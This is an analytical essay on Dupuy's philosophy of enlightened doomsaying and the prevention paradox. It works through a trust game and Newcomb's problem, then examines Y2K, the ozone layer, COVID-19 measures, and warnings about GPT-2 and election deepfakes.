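Dupuy also has a more democratic version, in which a group makes a prophecy about itself. His best example is French economic planning as Pierre Massé conceived it. According to the economist Roger Guesnerie, whom Dupuy quotes, the planners used consultation and research to produce an image of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable and sufficiently credible" to set off the actions that would make it real. If the plan shows the car industry growing by a third, steelmakers who believe it build new mills, carmakers who see the mills going up order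 more presses, and the industry grows by a third. Everybody knows that the planned future depends on what they all do, but each firm treats it as given when making its own decisions. Dupuy describes this as a convention under which people regard the future as necessary but not as fate. The closure condition matters here too, because without it any utopia could serve as a plan.

The planning example shows that people can coordinate around a future they treat as fixed, but not that they need a new metaphysics to do so. An economist could say that the industry might grow or stagnate, depending on what firms expect, and that the plan gets them all to expect growth. Dupuy himself notes that Guesnerie's wording reflects the spirit of rational expectations, the economic theory in which people's forecasts match what their behaviour produces.

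Planning also needs the cooperation of those whose actions matter. Shores doubts that companies profiting from fossil fuels would adopt a shared picture of the future that costs them money. He thinks other people may lose the will to act once they realise this. A steelmaker had a reason to want Massé's plan to come true, but an oil company has no such reason to support a plan that would make its oil worthless.

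### A game of trust

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, brought reasoning in projected time into game theory. In one of their example games, Peter first decides whether to trust Mary. If he does, Mary decides whether to return his trust or betray him.

| Outcome | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter declines | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts, Mary returns his trust | 1 | 1 |
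| Peter trusts, Mary betrays him | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists normally solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last move. If Peter trusts Mary, she gets 1 by cooperating or 2 by betraying him, so she betrays him. Peter foresees that trusting her would leave him with −1, so he declines, and both get 0. Both would have preferred to get 1 each. Promising to cooperate would not help Mary, since she would have the same reason to break the promise when her turn came.

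Fourny and colleagues look instead for an outcome that both players could know in advance and would still bring about. Suppose they both knew that Mary was going to betray Peter. Peter would then decline, because 0 is better than −1, and the betrayal would never happen. Nobody can correctly predict it, so the players rule it out as impossible. Fourny and colleagues say that Peter's other move has "preempted" it. Peter can now get 0 by declining or 1 by trusting Mary, so he trusts her, and Mary takes the only outcome left to her, in which they get 1 each. If both players had known this outcome in advance, neither would have acted differently, so the prediction is stable. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), which also uses this game, calls the solution the only outcome that is "immune to its prediction".

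An ordinary game theorist will object that Mary can still take the 2, since Peter has already trusted her and nothing she does can change that. Fourny and colleagues reply that she reasons differently about the past. If she had been going to betray Peter, he would have foreseen it and declined, and she would not be making a choice. They compare this with Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take either an opaque box alone or the opaque box plus a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if he foresaw that the player would leave the transparent one. "Two-boxers" say that the money is either there or not, and take both. "One-boxers" say that if they took both, the predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so they take only the opaque box. Fourny and colleagues consider both rational, given their different assumptions.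 Their own solution is for players who all reason like one-boxers and know this about one another.

Three conjectures that Dupuy made in 2000 have since been proved for finite games in which players move in turn, see all the earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. In these games, a solution of this kind always exists, there is only one, and no other outcome would be better for both players. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) reports that games in which players choose without seeing one another's moves also have at most one solution, and that no other outcome would be better for everyone. But some of these games have no solution, because no outcome would still occur if everyone could foresee it.

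The theorems show that reasoning from a fixed future can be consistent and useful, since Peter and Mary do better than ordinary players would. But the theorems assume that everyone is completely predictable. If Peter might fail to notice that Mary plans to betray him, the argument no longer rules out betrayal. If he missed such plans more than half the time, and always trusted her when she was honest, she would do better on average by planning to betray him.

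### Why doom is the hard case

In the trust game, the players can exclude the bad outcome because predicting it would prevent it. The same seems true of nuclear war. If everybody knew that a war was coming, they would do all they could to stop it, so nobody can correctly predict the war and the players may exclude it.

But in projected time, an event that is not going to happen is impossible, and people see no reason to guard against the impossible, so a war that is not in the future deters nobody. If the war is in the future as the fixed point, people either react and stop it, in which case it was not the fixed point, or conclude that nothing they do can help. In *MAD Thinking*, a review of two of Dupuy's books, Timothy Bryar explains that Dupuy finds the same paradox in nuclear deterrence, which must work perfectly but fails if it does, because a war that cannot happen frightens nobody.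 Dupuy says the prophet of doom has to use the logic of a self-fulfilling prophecy to solve the problem of a self-defeating one.

An impossible outcome may still influence people. Mary's betrayal is impossible, yet she is honest because of what Peter would have done had he foreseen it. Fourny and colleagues explain that players can work out what would follow from a false assumption without any of it being real. Shores also asks why it wouldn't be enough to announce a future without the catastrophe, since people who fully believed in projected time could then only do things that led to that future.

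Dupuy's best answer comes from the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, whom he quotes in 2020. Jaspers wrote that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, while people who are certain of peace become careless and drift into war without wanting to. If Jaspers was right about the second group, an announcement of peace is not a fixed point either, because the reaction to it would produce a war. And if a believable announcement of war would make people prevent it, as Dupuy hopes, both announcements are self-defeating, as in the Covid-19 example. Forecasters can often avoid this problem by announcing an intermediate probability, but Dupuy does not want to use one.

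### From an accident to an indeterminate future

Dupuy first tried to adapt Guesnerie's description of the French plan. In his version, the doomsayer would produce an image of the future catastrophic enough to repel people and credible enough to make them prevent it. Dupuy admits that this refutes itself, because an image of a catastrophe that people prevent is not an image of the future. His solution in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) was to add an exception, so that people will act to prevent the catastrophe "barring an accident", in the English version that Bryar quotes. The fixed future then includes the catastrophe, but only as an accident.

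In his 2005 paper, Dupuy called the probability of this accident ε (epsilon), a very small number. He argued that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε only because it fails with probability ε. If ε were exactly zero, the catastrophe would be absent from the future and could not deter anybody.

This version can be written as an ordinary response function, which requires neither a loop in time nor a necessary future. Suppose the probability of war is 90 percent if the forecaster announces no danger, and 0.1 percent if he announces any danger, however small. The only correct forecast is 0.1 percent. A forecaster who announces it is right, and he has also prevented a war that would probably have happened if he had said there was no danger.

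Dupuy anticipated and rejected this reading. He wrote that it would be "quite incorrect" to say that the *possibility* of an error makes deterrence work, as if error and success were two branches of the future. In his account, the error is already written into the future, "rather like a slip of the pen". He compared the fixed point to a quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in a combination of two states before anyone measures it. Here the two states are the catastrophe and its absence.

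By 2020 Dupuy no longer called ε a probability. He now wrote that the doomsayer should announce a necessary future that contains both the catastrophe, to deter people, and its absence, to give them hope. The catastrophe should have as little "weight" as possible, and an infinitesimal weight if it is a worldwide nuclear war. He calls such a future *indeterminate*. In a passage that Bryar quotes from *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy describes the catastrophe and its absence as a "conjunction of states", one of which will prove to have been necessary "once the present has selected it".

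Dupuy avoids the word "probability" because probabilities are divided among mutually exclusive alternatives, such as a coin landing heads or tails, and projected time has no alternatives. He therefore says that a necessary future contains only conjunctions ("this and that") and no disjunctions ("this or that"). In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, he writes of the "degree" of an outcome's "future necessity" instead of its probability.

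Dupuy had also made an earlier objection to using probabilities. Since Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, many decision theorists have been willing to assign a probability to any event, even one that can happen only once, as a measure of how strongly somebody believes it will happen. Dupuy thinks this treats every uncertainty as a gap in somebody's knowledge, whereas he thinks the uncertainty about our survival is in the world itself. But one could accept this and still use probabilities. Many physicists think the decay of a radioactive atom is uncertain in this way, and they calculate its probability very precisely.

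Quantum mechanics is not much help to Dupuy here, because physicists use the weights in a superposition to calculate how probable each result is. He seems to know this, since in 2020 he says he doesn't want to pursue an analogy that would raise too many problems. But without probability, it is hard to say what the weight measures. He says it should be as small as possible, so it must be able to vary. Yet he doesn't explain what a doomsayer or a general should do differently if the weight of a nuclear war is one in a million rather than one in a hundred.

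Dupuy illustrates the idea with the near miss, a catastrophe that almost happened, and with an image from Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report". In the story, three seers foresee crimes, and the police arrest people before they can commit them. If the seers disagree, the majority prevails, but the third seer's view stays on file as a minority report. Dupuy thinks a prophecy of doom should likewise announce the good news that people will avoid the disaster, with the disaster appearing only as a watermark does in paper. He also plays on two meanings that "contain" has in both French and English, since the good news both includes the disaster and holds it back.

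Unlike Jonah, who told Nineveh that it would be overthrown, a prophet who followed Dupuy's advice would tell the city that it would survive, and add a dissenting opinion. The image of a minority report also fails to explain indeterminacy, because such a report is a forecast that will turn out to be either right or wrong. Disagreement among three precogs shows that the seers are unsure what will happen, which is the ordinary uncertainty Dupuy wanted to avoid.

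### Necessary but not certain

The best-known French collapse theorists, or *collapsologues*, are Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who published *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse") in 2015. Dupuy complains that some collapse theorists confuse certainty with necessity, and then credit him with the idea, which he calls absurd, that the best way to avoid a catastrophe is to be certain of it. In his view, certainty concerns what people know, and necessity concerns how things are. He therefore thinks that C. P. Snow, who called nuclear war a "mathematical certainty", should have written "mathematical necessity".

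The distinction between necessity and certainty is valid, though limited. A digit of pi that nobody has calculated has its value necessarily, yet nobody is certain whether it is a 7. In the same way, a future could be necessary without anybody knowing what it contains.

But the doomsayer asks people to regard the *catastrophe* as necessary, not just some future or other. Anyone who fully accepts this must expect the catastrophe to happen, and is then hard to distinguish from someone who is certain of it. Anyone unsure whether it is necessary thinks only that it may happen, which Dupuy considers too weak a belief to motivate anyone. The example of pi doesn't provide indeterminacy either, because the unknown digit already has a definite value, while Dupuy wants a future that is both necessary and still indeterminate.

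Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, consider the dispute a misunderstanding and largely unfounded. They see the misunderstanding both in how Servigne and Stevens use Dupuy's ideas and in Dupuy's reasons for rejecting their work, and they trace it to what each side assumes a catastrophe to be. As an alternative, they draw on the distinction between an event and a situation made by Gaston Berger, the philosopher who coined the term *prospective*. The distinction is useful here because a nuclear war would begin on a particular day, while an industrial society could be collapsing for decades before everyone agreed that it was. Dupuy's puzzles about whether a future event is fixed are harder to apply to something without a date.

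Dupuy made the misunderstanding easy by subtitling his 2002 book *Quand l'impossible est certain*, "When the impossible is certain". Readers who concluded from it that they should treat the catastrophe as certain were not being careless. Dupuy does still disagree with Servigne and Stevens. Declerck and Macraigne themselves report that Servigne and Stevens base their certainty on scientific data and models, while Dupuy denies that a catastrophe can be certain in the way a scientific prediction can. But they disagree mainly about how much the evidence shows, and one can take either side without accepting projected time.

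Dupuy has another way of joining necessity to indeterminacy, which is to say that an event becomes necessary only when it happens, but from then on will always have been necessary. In *Enlightened Doomsaying*, he finds this attitude in tragedy and in ordinary life. After a personal disaster, people feel that it was bound to happen, although they did not think so beforehand. His example from tragedy is Oedipus killing his father at the crossroads, which seems both an accident and fate.

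Many people will recognise this feeling, but it gives the prophet little to announce. Before the event, he can say only that whatever happens, flood or dry weather, will turn out to have been necessary. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who has adopted much of Dupuy's theory, comes close to admitting this in an essay for The Philosophical Salon. He writes that both outcomes are part of a fixed future, and adds a sentence that someone who believed in occurring time could also accept: "Only the future, when it comes to pass, will tell."

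Shores reconstructs a version that is at least logically consistent. The prophet announces that, by some later date, the catastrophe will necessarily have happened. This statement is true when he makes it but becomes false if the date arrives and nothing has happened, because Dupuy allows the truth of statements about what is possible or necessary to depend on when somebody makes them. On this account, Jonah's prophecy was true on the first day and false on the fortieth. This removes the contradiction but also most of the value of a true prophecy, since the Ninevites wanted to know whether their city would fall, and a prophecy can now be true even if the city never falls. Shores also wonders what happens when the date passes. If the prophet names a new one, people will have a growing record of predicted catastrophes that did not happen, and the difference between prediction and outcome looks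 very much like a set of branches.

The problem remains even if the prophet names no date. The catastrophe would then be fated to happen at some time, and people could keep postponing it. Dupuy often describes it this way, and says they may be able to postpone it forever. But a catastrophe postponed forever never happens, and Dupuy defines an event that never happens in a necessary future as impossible, so the catastrophe would be both necessary and impossible.

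### Useful rather than true

Dupuy defends projected time as useful and does not claim that it is a true description of the world. In a 2013 talk at Stanford, quoted by Shores, he said that a metaphysics must be consistent and "not true, but useful" for the problems one wants to solve. He appeals to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that we might choose a non-Euclidean geometry over Euclid's because it is more convenient, not because it is truer.

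This answers the objection that time doesn't really form a loop. But if Dupuy doesn't claim that projected time is true, he can defend it only as consistent and useful, so its consistency matters more. Mathematicians have proved that non-Euclidean geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. Dupuy's closest equivalent is the theorem about games, which does not cover his hardest case. Fourny and colleagues assume that a game contains no chance moves and prove that it ends in one definite outcome. A future that includes an accident, or that contains both a catastrophe and its absence, is not a game of this kind. Dupuy has good support for saying that people can reason from a fixed future they want, as Peter and Mary do, but much less for saying that they can reason from one they are trying to avoid.

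Dupuy's main evidence for the usefulness of projected time is nuclear deterrence. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) concludes that only "existential deterrence" can preserve some of the rationality of nuclear deterrence, and he bases this on a metaphysics in which the actual and the potential coincide. Existential deterrence means, roughly, that the weapons deter by existing, without anyone having to make a believable threat to use them. But there could be other reasons why no nuclear war has happened since 1945, including luck, which Dupuy himself discusses. He also doubts that the nuclear powers have often practised deterrence in its pure form.

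Dupuy's solution is also in some tension with his aim, which was to help people who know about a catastrophe but do not believe in it. He offers them an account of time without asking them to think it true, and it is not clear why adopting a convenient metaphysics would make them believe in the catastrophe more firmly. The French planners avoided this difficulty because a firm that acted on the plan could see other firms doing the same, whereas people who avert a catastrophe get no comparable sign that it was coming.

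## The prevention paradox: averted disaster or false alarm?

People who prevent a catastrophe may still find evidence that it was coming. If they find no such evidence, or forget it, their effort soon looks foolish. In KSJD's interview *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasnt* (2024), the historian Zachary Loeb says that if you do what a crisis requires, people often "will then remember it as being a joke."

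### One name, two paradoxes

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the term "prevention paradox" for a different problem. Rose (1981) pointed out in *Strategy of prevention* that a measure can greatly benefit a population but offer little to each participant. Seat belts save many lives, but nearly everyone who buckles up on a given day would have arrived safely without one.

The paradox arises because many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In birth data that Rose used, mothers under 30 had less than one chance in a thousand of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had about half of all such babies because most mothers were under 30. Mothers of 40 and over, whose risk was many times higher, had only 13 percent. Thompson, a philosopher, doubts that Rose's observation is a paradox in the philosophers' sense, but he thinks it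 raises the moral question of whether a government should introduce a measure from which the typical person cannot expect to gain.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, "prevention paradox" took on another meaning. The 2020 article *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking* points out that people undervalue or resent prevention because its benefits are hidden, and calls this a modern example of Rose's paradox. Others call it the preparedness paradox, a name writers on military and financial matters have used occasionally since at least 1949.

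In Rose's paradox, a driver who says that he would probably have been fine without the seat belt is right. The newer sense, which is the one that matters for warnings, involves a mistake, because people conclude from the absence of a disaster that there was never any danger. The two senses are related, since Rose also remarked that doctors get few grateful patients from preventive medicine because its successes are non-events. But a health ministry can compare thousands of drivers who wore seat belts with thousands who didn't, while nobody can make such a comparison for a one-off catastrophe.

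### How much a non-event shows

When precautions usually work, the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that a warning was unsound. Suppose that 50 of 100 warnings are sound, meaning that the danger is real. People act on all 100, and their action averts a real danger 90 percent of the time. Disaster then follows 5 of the sound warnings, but not the other 45 or the 50 unsound ones. Of the 95 warnings with no disaster, 45 were sound, so the absence of a disaster lowers the chance that a given warning was sound from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

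If nobody acted, and real dangers passed without harm 20 percent of the time by luck, no disaster would follow 10 of the 50 sound warnings and all 50 unsound ones. The share of sound warnings among those not followed by disaster would then fall to 17 percent.

People can learn more from what they find while preventing the disaster. Suppose inspectors look for a trace of the danger, such as a fault that would have caused an accident, and find it in 90 percent of real cases and 20 percent of false ones. They are then 4.5 times as likely to find a trace if the danger was real, so finding one raises the probability that it was real from 47 percent to 80 percent.

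| What people see | Sound warnings | Unsound warnings | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| They act, no disaster | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Nobody acts, no disaster | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| They act, no disaster, trace found | 40.5 | 10 | 80% |

People who mock a heeded warning are reading the third row when they should be reading the second. But 47 is still slightly less than 50, and a quiet outcome never makes it more likely that the warning was sound, however hard people worked to prevent the disaster. The more reliable the prevention, the less people learn from a quiet outcome, and they would learn nothing if prevention never failed. Someone who thought beforehand that the warning had a 5 percent chance of being sound should still think it about 5 percent likely afterwards.

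Another kind of evidence comes from people who ignored the warning. If one region did nothing and escaped, and a real danger would have spared it only 20 percent of the time, the 47 percent drops to 15. If inspectors elsewhere also found the trace, the result is 45 percent, close to where everything started. (This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which in real cases they rarely are.)

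The trace has to be something that would be rare without the danger. Anyone who searches a million lines of code will find errors, so finding some is weak evidence that the danger was real.

### The Y2K bug

In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, people feared that power, banking and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs, though that figure is poorly documented, and very little seemed to go wrong when the date came.

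Martyn Thomas (2017) argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that the repairs averted serious harm. He had led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K services, so he knew the subject well but also had a stake in the answer. His best evidence comes from organisations that moved their clocks forward. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000. The computers could not recognise the date, so they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran a similar test at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

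Some faults escaped the search. In January 2000, a laboratory program used by nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth. As a result, more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. Nobody noticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusually high number of babies had the condition.

These cases show that the bug was real and could hurt people, but not that it would have caused a general collapse. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said soon after the date that experts had convinced him two years earlier that "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody did any more work. This conditional warning described a much larger failure than a locked car plant.

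The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K achieved nothing. He has a stake too, having published sceptical newspaper articles in 1999. His evidence in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) comes mainly from countries and businesses that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Governments in Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored it, and many of America's 23 million small businesses were unprepared. Few of them had serious trouble. Quiggin adds that countries relying on old mainframes should have suffered most if old code was the problem.

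Italy is a poor example of a country that did nothing about Y2K. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that a widely repeated figure of £1.6 million for Italy's spending covered only the running costs of a coordinating body. Thomas cites an estimate of $2.5 billion for public and private spending, or about $97 per telephone line, roughly half the American figure of $195. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how many computers a country has. Italians also got more for their money, because early starters had already pressed suppliers to fix their products and had paid for tools that cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or more to a few cents.

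Quiggin replies that if late starters could rely on other people's work, Australia could have done the same. The American council in charge of the effort explained the calm among small firms by saying that they had fixed their faults quickly and told nobody. Quiggin takes this to mean that "fix on failure", or repairing things when they break, would have been good enough for nearly everything except a few critical systems.

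The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives stronger evidence against the larger fears than Italy does. Many of the worst predictions concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of them would fail. Tests later in 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairing some chips does not change how often others fail a test, so the difference came from an error in the original estimate rather than from prevention.

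The committee nevertheless judged the spending necessary, given what people knew in 1998. It admitted some surprise that so little had gone wrong abroad. One reason it suggested was that it had underestimated how much work other countries would do in the last two months of 1999. Some forecasters call this kind of error sleepwalk bias. The committee also warned that the full extent of the failures might never be known. Companies and governments had no reason to report them, and 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many in those countries.

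The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, announced in February 2000 that the bug would otherwise have significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world. Disruption on that scale is plausible, but Koskinen's end of the world as we knew it is much less so. Given the faults found in testing, repairs probably prevented many separate failures, a few of them dangerous. They are unlikely to have prevented a collapse, given the results of the chip tests and how well those who prepared little fared. Sceptics deserve some credit because, as Quiggin recalls in *Y2K*, they predicted during 1999 that little would go wrong even for businesses and countries that had done little or nothing.

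### Ozone and COVID-19

The ozone layer is a clearer case of an averted disaster, because part of the damage occurred before people prevented the rest. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm living things. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into this layer and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

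Panels of the US National Research Council estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 16 percent in 1979 but only 2 to 4 percent in 1984, so the danger seemed to be shrinking. Then in 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had already fallen by about a third, which nobody had predicted. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. That same season, research aircraft flying into the ozone hole found that ozone dropped where reactive chlorine rose. That pattern is hard to explain unless chlorine was destroying the ozone, so it was much better evidence of a real danger than a bug in a payroll program.

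Models can estimate what would have happened without the treaty. Newman, Oman, Douglass and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, about two thirds of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2065.

The 3 percent growth rate is open to question, since manufacturers might have switched to other gases without a treaty, and consumers had already turned against spray cans in the 1970s. However, slower growth would mostly have postponed the damage, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists can also check the chemistry against the real atmosphere, where chlorine has declined since the treaty and the Antarctic ozone hole has begun to shrink. Hardly anyone who knows the evidence doubts that a disaster was averted,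 though its size remains uncertain.

The danger of COVID-19 is not in question either, but people disagree about what reduced it. Flaxman, Mishra, Gandy and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated that government measures and the accompanying changes in behaviour had saved about 3.1 million lives in eleven countries by early May 2020, when about 130,000 people there had died of the disease.

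Flaxman and colleagues estimated infections from deaths, and allowed the rate of transmission to change when a government introduced a measure. They then calculated how many people would have died had transmission stayed at its initial level. They acknowledged that this would overstate the deaths averted, because people who saw hospitals filling up would have stayed at home to some extent whatever their government did.

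*The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (Soltesz et al., 2020) replied that the data could not separate the effects of measures that governments had introduced within days of one another. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, the model attributed to a ban on public events much of the effect that it attributed to lockdowns elsewhere. *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent* (Chin, Ioannidis, Tanner and Cripps, 2021) compared the model with another from the same research group. In the second model, lockdowns had little or no effect because transmission had already dropped by the time they began.

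These critics show that "we averted it" contains two claims, that the danger was real and that the remedy worked, and that the first can be true even if the second is doubtful. None of them shows that the virus would have been harmless if everybody had carried on as normal.

### Two alarms about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. It withheld the largest version, citing fears that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It then released larger versions in stages, and in November published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, saying that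 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The dates suggest that OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model is not the reason there was no wave of fake news. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own model of the same size, built from OpenAI's published description. OpenAI released the original in November, less than nine months after first withholding it, and none followed. OpenAI may have used the time to study detection and start a debate about what AI researchers should publish, but nobody has identified a disinformation campaign that the delay prevented.

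The fear had some basis. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2022), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested news stories written by GPT-2 on American readers. Most could not tell the stories from human writing, which supports the warning, but reading them did little to change anyone's views on policy. In May 2024, five years after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that were using its newer models. None seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience from using them.

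These later operations make OpenAI's general concern look reasonable, but they don't show that its specific warning about GPT-2 was right, just as an epidemic in 2030 would not show that someone was right to predict one for 2020. The alarm was probably premature and somewhat exaggerated, though it seems to have done little harm.

Warnings about deepfakes in elections were louder. Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos made with AI to show people doing or saying things they never did. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. About half the world's population lived in countries due to vote that year. Later that month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a deepfake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

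Researchers who counted AI fakes after the 2024 elections found fewer than people had feared. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Stockwell, 2024) identified 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) covers cases from around the world. In half of them, the makers had not meant to deceive anyone. Some candidates, for instance, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI, by editing a photograph or hiring an actor.

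Both studies could count only fakes that somebody had found, so they may have missed recordings that circulated in private chat groups. It is also very hard to measure whether a false clip changed how anyone voted.

Prevention is a more plausible explanation here than it is with GPT-2. In February 2024 American regulators ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without consent, and twenty technology companies promised to detect and label deceptive election content. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. Those refusals are weak evidence of prevention, because the figure does not distinguish attempts to deceive voters from jokes.

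The rules did not cover everyone, however. Anyone could run freely available image and voice generators on their own computer, and in August 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI gave its customers an image generator that readily produced pictures of politicians. Some people did make deepfakes, but the expected flood of convincing ones did not appear. Like the case of the unprepared businesses on 1 January 2000, this suggests that the forecasters had overestimated the danger, at least for that year. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that making false claims was never the hard part. People mostly accept misinformation that fits what they already believe, so a crude fake works as well as a polished one.

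### Sailing in fog

A quiet period can mislead people even when nobody has prevented a disaster. Dupuy (2022), in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* ("Not with a bang but a long whimper"), describes catastrophes that are certain to happen at an unknown date, and argues that as one approaches, survivors may have more reason to think it is distant.

He takes the argument from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who told a story about a country under permanent fog. The country has ponds, lakes and oceans, and a sailor on one of them cannot tell which it is, because he can see the far shore only when it is within a day's sail. If the shore doesn't appear for a long time, he is probably on a large body of water and has good reason to expect a long voyage ahead. He therefore thinks he is furthest from the shore just before he sees it.

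This reasoning works only if the sizes follow what Dupuy calls a fractal distribution, in which extreme cases are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that a crossing takes more than *t* days is proportional to 1/*t*. Half of the crossings that have lasted ten days will last at least ten more, and half of those that have lasted a hundred days will last at least a hundred more. The chance of arriving on the next day falls from about 9 percent after ten days to about 1 percent after a hundred. The reasoning fails under other distributions. A person who has lived to 90 should not expect another 90 years, and if the risk is the same every day, the expected wait stays the same however much time has passed.

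Dupuy says that Mandelbrot found such a distribution in the time before a financial bubble bursts, so that euphoria peaks right before the crash. He guesses that the fraudster Bernard Madoff felt the same way, because every year his scheme survived gave him more reason to think it would last, even though he knew it had to collapse. Dupuy also applies the idea to the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has been saying for many years that the world has a few years to act, and the disaster seems to move further away as people approach it. Dupuy writes that when they reach it, they will still be saying there is time, and will be surprised even though they were told they would be.

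The sailor is reasoning correctly. Of all sailors who have been out for a hundred days, half have at least another hundred ahead of them, and only about one in a hundred will arrive the next day. Dupuy accepts this and insists that it is rational to believe both that the end must come and that it is far off. But it would be irrational to let the lookout go to bed because the voyage has been quiet. If the voyage ends at a reef, a crew that relaxes a little more each day will be least prepared when it gets there.

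Dupuy concludes that optimists should be doomsayers because they are optimists, since their growing confidence is what one would expect before a crash. But he assumes the catastrophe is certain. Someone still deciding whether to believe a warning cannot assume that, and for them quiet years are also evidence that there may be no danger. Honest fund managers have long runs of good years too, so telling them from Madoff takes an audit, which is a search for traces of fraud.

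Dupuy mentions artificial intelligence once in the article, listing it with synthetic biology and nanobiotechnology among the technologies that transhumanists want humanity to use in a dangerous pursuit of a posthuman future. He does not say whether the time until an AI catastrophe would follow a fractal distribution, and nobody has data that could show whether it would.

### When "it worked" is only an excuse

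If no disaster follows a warning, the warning may have been either sound or false, so anyone whose prediction fails can say that people averted the disaster by listening. Quiggin saw this happening inside organisations before 2000. A manager who recommended fixing faults as they appeared stood to gain little if he was right, and risked blame or a lawsuit if something broke. Recommending checks on everything was safe, because he could always credit the checks if nothing went wrong.

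Dupuy's doomsayer loses whatever happens, while these managers could not lose, because different people judged them. The public laughed at the Y2K panic, but no court or shareholder punished a company for spending too much. Nor did anybody seriously examine whether the spending was worthwhile. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government's official account of the results was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat, some to sell equipment and some because they thought they had to in order to get attention. The second group were false prophets of Dupuy's kind, and they may have done some good. But they also left behind a story that, as Thomas complains, people now use to dismiss warnings about the climate.

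A warner who wants credit for averting a disaster therefore has to make a written record while the outcome is still uncertain. The record should state what the disaster is, how bad it would be, and the date by which it would happen. It should also state what response would avert the disaster and how much of that response is enough, including anything people might do on their own initiative. If people do much less than that and the date passes without the disaster, the warning has failed, as C. P. Snow's did. The record should also give the probability of the disaster with the response and without it. If the two are nearly equal, the response deserves little credit when the disaster doesn't happen.

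The warner should also list the signs that should appear beforehand if the danger is real, and estimate how often they would appear even if it isn't. The consultancy Gartner made a useful forecast of this kind when it estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999. Quiggin points out that this implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. When 1999 passed without a reported failure in any critical system, people had good reason to expect fewer problems before the date change arrived, but most of them ignored it.

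Where possible, the record should include a prediction of what will happen to those who do not act, since they provide a comparison, as Italy did imperfectly. A worldwide catastrophe would allow no such comparison, so the assessment would have to rely entirely on the traces. Someone other than the warner should make the assessment. Quiggin suggests an official sceptic, modelled on the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who used to argue against each proposed saint.

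OpenAI could have kept such a record for GPT-2. In February 2019 it could have written down how many disinformation campaigns it expected within a year of releasing the full model, and how many if it never released it. The full release that November would then have tested the warning, and by the end of 2020 the company could have announced whether the warning had been accurate.

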